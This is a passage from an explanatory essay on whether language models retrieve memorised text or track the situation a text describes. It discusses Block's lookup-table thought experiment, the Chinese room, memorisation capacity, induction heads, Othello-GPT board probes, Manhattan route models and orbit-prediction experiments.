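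The mathematician Claude Shannon showed what such tables can do in "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" (1948), which gives a series of approximations to English. The first sample used 26 letters and a space, all equally likely. The next gave each letter its frequency in English, and the following two made each letter depend on the previous one and then on the previous two. Shannon then chose whole words, first by frequency alone and then based on the previous word. This can be done by hand with a book, by picking a letter, opening the book at another page, reading until that letter appears, writing down the letter after it, and repeating the process with the new letter. With two letters of context, the sample contained near-words such as "demonstures". With one word of context, it included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", though the whole passage made no sense.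 Shannon observed that the samples stayed coherent over about twice the range used to construct them.

The table grows exponentially as the context gets longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible contexts of 20 tokens. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. There are about eight times as many possible contexts of just three tokens, so that text cannot contain them all. Most possible contexts are nonsense, but people constantly write new sensible ones, and a table has no entry for them.

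### A conversation from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block ignored this practical limit and imagined a complete table. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person might type.

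In Block's thought experiment, a large team lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. When a judge types sentence A, a machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for an hour, whatever the judge types. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

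The example shows that behaviour does not determine mechanism, even if behaviour includes all the replies a system would give to questions nobody asks. The two XOR circuits showed the same thing on a smaller scale. Block also draws the stronger conclusion that a system's internal processing helps determine whether its behaviour is intelligent. That processing need not be human-like, since Block would accept Martians as intelligent even if their psychology worked quite differently from ours.

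Philosophers dispute this stronger conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal process. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that the table needn't come from a team of writers. If a program could model a human mind, an automatic procedure could turn it into a table by working out its replies in advance. He argues that anyone who would attribute mental states to the program should also attribute them to the table. Neither argument affects the narrower point about mechanism, since retrieving an answer is a different process from working it out, even when the answer is the same.

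The thought experiment does not show that anyone could build such a machine or that training could produce one. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful options for each, and replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition. He suggests ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but concedes that they only delay the combinatorial explosion. A language model, however, has to fit into a computer. A model with a trillion weights would have one weight for every 10⁸² possible contexts of 20 tokens.

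### The Chinese room and the octopus

Two other thought experiments often come up in the same discussions, but they are mainly about meaning. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but he can follow the rules to match symbols by shape alone and hand back others in response. People outside read the symbols as questions about a story and find his answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle still understands none of the Chinese, and he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

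The best-known objection is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally, and would still not understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a reply by Cole, who questions whether a part can judge the whole. Cole imagines that each neuron in an English speaker's brain is conscious. The neurons might find it absurd that together they understand English, since none of them does, yet the speaker understands it.

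The rulebook in Searle's Chinese room could contain a table of answers, a simulation of the restaurant in the story, or any other program. Searle says that machines with the same inputs and outputs but operating on different principles are "not the point at all", because he means his argument to apply to every program. If the argument succeeds, it applies equally to a model that looks up text and one that tracks the situation in detail, so it gives no reason to expect one mechanism over the other.

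Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as marks on a page, cannot learn meaning, because meaning links expressions to intentions, which are about things outside language. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intention i. Understanding is recovering i from e.

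In their example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It can manage small talk. When the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus notices that "coconut" and "rope" appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nails", and replies with the praise that usually followed messages about those. But when the speaker is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

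One reply is that text contains some of the missing links. For example, public Java code includes tests that pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs. Bender and Koller answer that a learner must already be able to recognise and interpret these tests, which gives it more than form. Another reply is that, with enough text, the octopus could learn to produce suitable answers without learning meaning. Bender and Koller respond that people always have new things to say, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs".

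This last response is a claim about mechanism, and it leaves out procedures that generate answers. In the even-process example, a single stored bit is enough to predict correctly after infinitely many different histories. Whether such a procedure exists for conversation is an empirical question. In 2019, GPT-2 answered the bear message with "You're not going to get away with this!", while current assistants can give usable advice. Developers train many assistants on images and human ratings as well as text, so their success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. A model could predict every reply correctly and still lack meaning as Bender and Koller define it.

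The phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Bender and others, mixes the two issues in a similar way. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Yetman points out that this could mean only that models combine tokens according to their statistics, which is true of any language model. It could also mean that they draw at random from a learned table, which is a claim about their algorithm.

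### How often counts match a model's prediction

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared transformers with rules based on counts from their training data. Each of the 378 distinct rules uses up to seven preceding tokens, and either keeps each token, ignores it or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule pools the counts for every context of the form "the ___ dog". For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether both had the same most likely token. Nguyen also made a simpler comparison with one fixed rule, which uses the counts for the longest run of most recent tokens found in the training data.

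The main model had 160 million weights and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. On new stories, the rules and the model agreed on the most likely token in these percentages of cases:

| Maximum context in tokens | Best rule for each prediction | Fixed back-off rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 48.7 |
| 5 | 69.6 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 78.9 | 56.7 |

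For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figures with seven tokens were 68 and 44 percent. The back-off rule reached 44 percent with four tokens and didn't improve with longer contexts.

The higher figures overstate how much the rules explain, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. Nguyen calls the result a description and not an explanation, since the method gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit. The back-off rule is a fairer test because it makes its own predictions, but its probabilities often differ quite a lot from the model's even when the most likely token is the same. One measure of this difference is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all tokens, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no token in common. For back-off, it averaged 0.47 on TinyStories and 0.60 on Wikipedia. Agreement is also weak evidence about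 mechanism when the next word is obvious, because any good predictor will choose "time" after "once upon a".

Very small transformers provide more direct evidence of stored counts. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can read a table of next-token statistics directly from the weights of a transformer with no layers. A single attention layer adds patterns with a gap, such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". Larger models probably keep some of these statistics, and models learn the simplest ones first during training. Nguyen nevertheless expects token-level rules to be insufficient for present-day models, for example when someone asks for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

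### How much text the weights can hold

Models can also store particular passages. To measure the limit, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token from 2,048 equally likely ones. A random token carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits of information, so each sequence carries 704. Since the data contain no patterns, a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. For N sequences, the amount stored is

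memorised bits = 704N − Σᵢ [−log₂ q(sequence i)]

The sum is the number of bits needed to encode all the sequences using the model's predictions. As the researchers added sequences, the memorised amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

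Other experiments give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits per parameter for facts that a model sees 1,000 times in training, falling to 0.7 when each weight is compressed to four bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes these results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds 0.78 bits per parameter on a task with random labels. Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

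Even by the highest estimates, the model could store only a tiny part of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion weights could hold 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. The loss floor of 0.317 nats per byte that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used corresponds to about 1.8 bits per token, assuming four bytes per token. Even with ideal compression, the model could store about 0.1 percent of the text, or some 16 billion tokens. Storing that much would leave no space for the general knowledge of language that makes such compression possible.

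Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments with web text, where general patterns help prediction. The models memorised passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to improve on unseen text. One explanation is that a model without space for every passage has to use the same information for several of them. With large training sets and no duplicates, the models completed training passages only about as often as unseen ones, so a correct completion does not prove that the model stored the passage. However, ordinary training data contain many copies of some passages, and Yetman cites evidence that models memorise frequent text more often.

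### Copying from the context

A model can also look up text in its context, without having stored it in its weights. In the "Aunt Sally" example, two attention heads in different layers are enough to predict "Sally" after the second "Aunt":

1. At the position of "Sally", the earlier head attends to the token just before it. It adds a signal to the running vector that the previous token was "Aunt".
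2. At the second "Aunt", the later head computes a query that matches positions carrying this signal.
3. The key at "Sally" matches the query, so most of the attention goes there.
4. The later head copies information about "Sally" to the current position, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the match score. If the score is 6 at "Sally" and 0 at each of 20 other positions, "Sally" receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 95 percent, of the attention.

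Elhage and colleagues call the later head an induction head. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head predicts B after the next A. This also works for repeated sequences of random tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so the weights must contain a general copying procedure and not just a list of pairs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022 that switching off induction heads made small models much worse at using earlier text. Some of these heads also matched tokens that were similar but not identical, such as corresponding words in different languages.

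### What look-up cannot explain

Yetman argues that some behaviour requires internal states that count as representations under the four conditions from the street-map example: information, exploitability, robust behaviour and a causal role. A state R carries information about a feature z if learning z reduces uncertainty about R, meaning H(R) − H(R | z) > 0, where H is entropy. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances. Yetman holds that the four conditions together are sufficient for representation but doesn't claim that they are all necessary.

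A look-up table pairs inputs directly with outputs, so it needs no such states, but it also fails on any input it doesn't list. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12, for example, doesn't contain 13 × 12. Yetman therefore looks for cases where models succeed on inputs that training could not have supplied. One is Othello-GPT, which still made legal moves in the board game Othello when its training data left out a quarter of the possible games. Another comes from a 2022 study in which Patel and Pavlick showed a language model 60 pairs of colour names and numerical colour codes from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from other parts. The correct name was among its three most likely answers 34 percent of the time.

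To rule out memorised pairs of codes and names, Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour space, which paired every code with a different name but kept the distances and directions between colours the same. The model scored 36 percent on the rotated colours and 13 percent when they shuffled the pairs at random, which destroyed those relations. The model was still wrong in most cases, but a memorised table of ordinary colour codes could not account for the difference.

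Block's machine could pass these tests too, because its programmers could include any entry they liked. The evidence against look-up in a trained model is that training could not have supplied the required entries. This doesn't establish what the model does instead. Yetman gives the example of Maha, a driver who reaches a school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map, but she may also have tried every road or taken every right turn. Similarly, the language model BERT did well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, partly by checking whether the two sentences shared words. It failed when researchers chose sentences for which this heuristic gave the wrong answer.

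Defenders of the look-up view can propose a table that accepts approximate matches. A translation table that groups words by pairs of letters could translate "kitty" correctly without an entry for it, because the word resembles "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups then act as representations of features of the input. Once the table accepts approximate matches, the disagreement is largely about which features a model uses. A table organized by letter pairs would make very different errors from one organized by the locations of objects in a story.

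Yetman accepts that models sometimes retrieve stored answers. Retrieval is probably enough for set phrases, frequently repeated passages and isolated facts such as dates of birth, while induction heads can copy names and phrases from earlier in the text. Neither is enough when the next word depends on a change that the text only implies. An example is "Maria put the coin in the cup, then tipped the cup out over the sink. The coin is now in the". The previous "in the" was followed by "cup", so copying gives the wrong answer. To predict "sink", a model has to work out where the coin went.

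## Tracking the situation that the text describes

A model could predict "sink" by keeping a record of where the coin is and updating the record when Maria tips out the cup. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, that predicting text accurately requires records of this kind. Alan Thompson published an edited transcript as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023).

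### The detective novel

Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world". People and events produce text, so its statistical patterns depend on them. He argues that a network that compresses these patterns very well must learn some representation of the process behind them. His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers the suspects and is about to say the criminal's name. According to Sutskever, the better a network predicts that name, the better it understands the story. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that good prediction means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

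Two findings suggest that language models track the situation a text describes. An early OpenAI network, trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, developed a single neuron that tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Models trained only on text can also report that red is more similar to orange than to blue.

The argument depends on an unstated premise that no simpler computation is as accurate. In the novel, a simpler computation might be a rule of thumb that favours a frequently mentioned character with no obvious motive. Suppose there are six suspects. Guessing at random gives a loss of log 6 = 1.79 nats on the name. A rule that gives the true culprit a probability of 40 percent has a loss of 0.92 nats, and a reader who has solved the case and is 95 percent sure has a loss of 0.05 nats. The solver predicts the name better, but it is one word in a long novel,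 and differences on rare tokens hardly change the average loss. High accuracy on the culprit's name in many new novels would be better evidence that a network can solve mysteries.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of predicting well without tracking the situation. In a variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into any of seven columns with space left until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 picks a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. The Myhill–Nerode theorem rules this program out only if prediction has to be exact.

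### What counts as a world model

Sutskever says that the network learns a "world model", a term that researchers use in several senses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experiments can test. Let w be a situation in the world and α(w) the text or other data that it produces. The first part of a network, f₁, turns this data into internal activity, and the second part, f₂, turns the activity into an output. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, φ and g, such that

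φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here φ describes the situation directly, and g reads a description from the network's activity. In the coin example, φ(w) is the coin's location, and g could be a linear probe. The equation requires the two descriptions to match, at least approximately. The functions must be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the coin's location itself.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the same description from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of countries and capitals, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that finding geographical coordinates inside a language model doesn't show that the model worked them out. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function can read it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative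 has to represent that distinction, so finding it inside the network would be unsurprising.

A world model is "causal" if changing it changes the output in the corresponding way. The neuron in the review network passed this test, because the network wrote positive reviews when researchers fixed the neuron at one value and negative reviews when they fixed it at another. The neuron was only a partial cause of the output, since a review's sentiment doesn't determine its next character. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect general-purpose language models to have at most "local" world models, which work for only some kinds of text. They cite a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, in which a language model read descriptions of actions in a restricted setting. The model's activity contained information about the resulting situation, though probes recovered it far from perfectly.

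The definition doesn't require a network to simulate what would happen next or to be accurate. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the list of moves in a table, and it would have no world model under this definition. Vafa, Chen and colleagues instead use a behavioural standard, under which a model recovers the structure of its world if it allows exactly the valid continuations after every possible history. The tic-tac-toe table meets this standard. Conversely, a network could contain a representation of the board that affects its moves and still fail the standard, because other rules sometimes override that representation. Some disputes over whether a network has a world model are therefore about which definition to use.

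### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment on this subject uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "C5, C6". Its vocabulary has one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The lists include no description of the board, the colours or the rules.

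Predicting legal moves from such a list requires information that isn't explicit in the list. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black can open at C5, which traps D5 against E5 and turns it black. If White replies at C6, D5 is trapped on a diagonal against E4 and turns white again. If White replies at C4, D5 stays black. Black can therefore play D6 after "C5, C6" but not after "C5, C4", because D5 holds a white disc to trap only in the first case. A table could cover openings this short but not whole games, because there are far too many possible games.

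The main training set contained 20 million games made of random legal moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) points out that this makes the task different from that of a program such as AlphaZero, which learns to win. On new games, Othello-GPT's most probable move was legal 99.99 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for an untrained network.

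The researchers then trained a model on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, yet the model's top move was still legal 99.98 percent of the time. The model could not have memorised the test games, but it may have encountered many of the same positions, because different lists of moves can lead to the same board.

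Li and colleagues looked for the board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least about 20 percent of the time. Probes with one hidden layer had an error of only 1.7 percent when applied to the network's activations after its seventh layer. The same kind of probe had an error of 26.2 percent on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't simply computing the board from the list of moves.

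The linear probes did badly because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that the error of linear probes fell below 10 percent with these labels. The labels suit the task because the same rules for legal moves then apply on every turn. Whether a disc is black is an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot compute from two separate directions.

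### Editing the board

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network's predictions depend on this board. They chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and changed the activity x until the probe read it as black:

x′ = x − s ∂L/∂x

Here L measures the difference between the probe's reading and the desired board, and s is the step size. After a single edit, later layers took information from unedited activity and restored the original disc, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last.

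If the network uses the board, its predictions should match the moves that are legal on the edited board. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions before the edit averaged 2.68 errors across 1,000 positions from possible games, counting illegal moves among its top choices and legal moves missing from them. After the edit, the average fell to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions, where the edited boards could not occur in any legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Training could not have supplied the legal moves for these impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that the network computes moves from something like a board.

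The researchers also edited squares one at a time to find which ones affected a given move. In the model trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. A model trained on championship games depended on many other squares too, as one would expect if it were predicting a good player's moves.

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the prediction task with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. Models pretrained on ordinary text were often no better than models trained from scratch, and sometimes worse.

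The paper also presents evidence that the models represent the game similarly. A linear map from one model's activity to another's gave average cosine similarities of 74 to 93 percent for random games, where 100 percent would mean that the vectors point in the same direction. But these comparisons used models trained on only 20,000 games, which chose illegal moves 24 to 38 percent of the time, so the models may have shared an inaccurate representation. The replication therefore supports the original finding about legal moves more strongly than the finding about an internal board.

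### A board and many local rules

Othello-GPT doesn't seem to apply the rules of the game with one uniform procedure. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg write that it also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics". In a 2024 analysis, jylin04 and others describe its calculation as a "bag of heuristics". One such rule might cover only a single line of squares, making D6 more probable when D5 holds an opponent's disc and D4 holds one of the player's own. A network could combine hundreds of rules like this without having any general procedure for finding trapped discs.

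This is consistent with the editing experiments. The rule about D6 works only if something in the network records who owns D5 and D4, and the network could use other local rules to keep that record up to date. The definition of a world model covers which variables the network represents and uses, but not how it calculates them. A collection of local rules would still be more fragile than a general procedure, because a position that no rule covers could lead to an illegal move. The network makes errors on only one move in 10,000, so such positions must be rare in random games.

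### Valid directions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues used the streets of Manhattan for a test based on behaviour. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One set of sequences used the shortest routes, another used routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third used random walks. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on these sequences.

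The models did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, and 96 to 99 percent of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97 percent of the time. Linear probes also recovered the current intersection in more than 90 percent of cases.

The researchers then compared which continuations a model allowed after two routes, counting a continuation as allowed if the model gave each of its tokens a probability above 1 percent. If both routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The compression score is the share of such pairs for which the model allowed the same continuations. If the routes differ in intersection or destination, some continuations may be possible after only one of them. The distinction score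 is the share of these continuations that the model allowed after the right route and rejected after the other.

| Training routes | Location probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores of the first two models are partly due to their training data. Shortest routes leave out most legal turns, so a good predictor of shortest routes should give those turns low probabilities. That doesn't explain the random-walk model's compression score. This model had seen all sorts of turns, but in half the cases it still treated two routes to the same place as if different turns were possible after each.

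Vafa, Chen and colleagues also drew the map implied by this model's routes. Their method kept every intersection in its true position and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets that ran east but were labeled "northwest", and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. These routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the model's false streets.

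The faults mattered when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. Replacing 1 percent of turns reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99 to 66 percent, and replacing 10 percent reduced it to 6 percent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51 percent of the time when three-quarters of its turns were replaced. Most detours create histories that cannot occur among shortest routes, so the training loss doesn't constrain the shortest-route model's predictions after them, just as it doesn't constrain predictions after 010 in the even stream.

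Othello-GPT did better on the same tests when it was trained on random games. That version did well on both scores and played almost perfectly after forced changes to its moves. The version trained on championship games failed immediately. Random play and random walks include situations that experts and efficient drivers avoid, which may be why models trained on them behave more coherently.

The researchers also tested language models of the time on puzzles about where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its compression score was only 0.21. This shows that a model could solve the puzzles without consistently tracking the remaining possibilities, though the result is weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

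### Accurate orbits and a missing force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked how a trained model learns a new task. A physicist can use Newton's laws to answer many questions about a planet besides where it will be next. If a network has learned those laws, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict other quantities that depend on them. The researchers call this a test of the network's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions before others.

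The researchers simulated planets orbiting stars and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of their positions. The model predicted the orbits of new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which in Newton's theory is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly. With training on 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by its predictions. It returned a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison system that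 received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Part of this comparison may be unfair to the transformer. A planet's orbit around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. Someone who knew Newton's laws and saw only the positions could calculate the planet's acceleration but would have trouble calculating the force. The comparison system received the masses, so it didn't have this problem. In a broader test with 100 small data sets, the model also gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues conclude that it had learned heuristics for particular tasks rather than a single set of laws.

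They applied the same kind of test to Othello by assigning a random label, 0 or 1, to each board and training models on a few examples. A model that uses the board should give the same label to any two games that lead to the same position. A transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.703 on this, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained transformer scored 0.708. The trained model was worse at giving different positions different labels, scoring 0.624 against the untrained model's 0.843. It tended to group together boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained models to output the whole board, the boards that the models got wrong often still had the correct set of legal moves.

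This need not conflict with the successful edits to Othello-GPT. The final vector has to supply only the next move, and a transformer can leave other details of the board for later because it can still attend to the earlier moves. In Othello-GPT, the error of the best board probes rose from 1.7 percent after the seventh layer to 4.6 percent after the last. A network could therefore use a detailed representation of the board in its middle layers that is still hard to use for a new task.

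Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, offers a further reason to keep the tests apart. In Wu's example, two systems have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both can answer any question about the map, including new ones. When they receive reports about a new area, one draws a new map and the other keeps the old one. No test of route-finding on the original map could have revealed this difference. Wu argues that using a representation and acquiring a new one are separate abilities, so evidence for one doesn't establish the other. The edits to Othello-GPT show that the model uses a representation of the board, while the tests by Vafa, Chang and colleagues examine what a model can learn next.

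### Kepler and Newton

There is more than one way to predict an orbit. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, so one can fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and follow it to the next. Isaac Newton explained the motion by a force. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

rₜ₊₁ = 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − (Δt)² GM rₜ / |rₜ|³

Here rₜ is the planet's current position relative to the star, and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends its path towards the star. For a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, suppose the last two positions are (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0). The straight line leads to (1.0199, 0.1987), and the force term changes this to (0.9799, 0.1987). Someone using Kepler's method would fit the circle and move the planet another 0.2 radians along it, to (0.9801, 0.1987),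 without calculating a force. The two predictions differ by about 0.0001.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit model of Vafa, Chang and colleagues had not learned the force. The first problem they found was how the model represented space. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token with a random initial embedding, so neighbouring intervals started out as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network cannot easily calculate a force that depends on distance if it represents positions inaccurately.

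One remedy is to use fewer intervals or more data. In experiments with simple waves, the error of the learned map, 1 − R², was proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of intervals and D is the amount of training data. Halving the number of intervals reduced the error by a factor of about 2.5. The other remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and train it to output numbers, which from the start preserves the distances between coordinates. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had tried this but found that tokens worked better.

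Liu and colleagues traced that disadvantage to errors that build up. When a network generates an orbit, each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Small errors grew until the planet fell into the star or flew away. Tokens limit this growth because every output must be one of a fixed set of positions. The researchers therefore added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, the network that used ordinary numbers outperformed the one that used tokens at every amount of data they tried.

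These changes produced an accurate predictor, but it still did not represent the force precisely. Liu and colleagues then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. Newton's rule needs only the last two, whereas fitting an ellipse benefits from many. They trained linear probes to recover the force and the parameters of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes:

| Positions in the context | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
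|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a short context the network represented the force almost perfectly, and with a long one it represented the ellipse. The same prediction task therefore led to two different world models, depending on the context length. In these simulations GM was always 1, so the current position determined the force per unit of mass, and two positions were enough to work out the ellipse. Both networks received the information needed to calculate both quantities. The probe scores of 0.9 show only which quantity each network had put into a form that a linear map can read accurately, not whether the network used it.

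The setting was also simpler than the original, which had two different time steps. If the star's mass varied too, a predictor would need more than two positions, because it would have to estimate the mass from earlier ones. So a short context will not always lead a model to learn Newton's laws.

The network with the long context predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. This is a difficulty for Sutskever's argument. Gravity produced all the orbits, but the better predictor represented their shape and not the force. The loss measured only prediction error, so training did not favor representing the force over a description that predicted better. An ellipse is still a fact about the planet's motion, so this network is no more a look-up table than the other.

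If a collision changed a planet's velocity halfway through a sequence, the two methods would make different predictions. Newton's rule needs only two positions from after the collision, whereas an ellipse fitted to the whole sequence would mix points from two different orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network that represents force would predict better in unfamiliar situations.

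## Calculating an answer by different algorithms

Kepler's and Newton's methods give slightly different predictions, so accuracy alone can be enough to choose between them. But in tasks with exact answers, two models can both be right every time and differ only in how they calculate.

### Following shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of five objects in a row through a series of shuffles. The model must give the current order after each shuffle. The input contains only the shuffles, so the model cannot look up its earlier answers. By a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986, many other tracking problems, including the simulation of any finite automaton, can be converted into shuffles of five objects.

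Five digits describe a shuffle. Each gives the new place of the object that stood in the corresponding place, so 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects and leaves the others alone. The sequential method applies the shuffles to the row one at a time:

| Step | Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 42315 | D B C A E |
| 2 | 12534 | D B A E C |
| 3 | 21345 | B D A E C |
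| 4 | 15342 | B C A E D |

The associative method combines the shuffles with each other before applying them to the row. Shuffle 1 moves the object in place 1 to place 4, and shuffle 2 moves the object in place 4 to place 3, so together they move it from place 1 to place 3. Doing this for all five places combines the first two shuffles into 32514. Shuffles 3 and 4 likewise combine into 51342, and these two results combine into 31254. This single shuffle turns A B C D E into B C A E D, the same answer as before. The method works because composing shuffles is associative, so the grouping doesn't matter as long as the shuffles stay in order.

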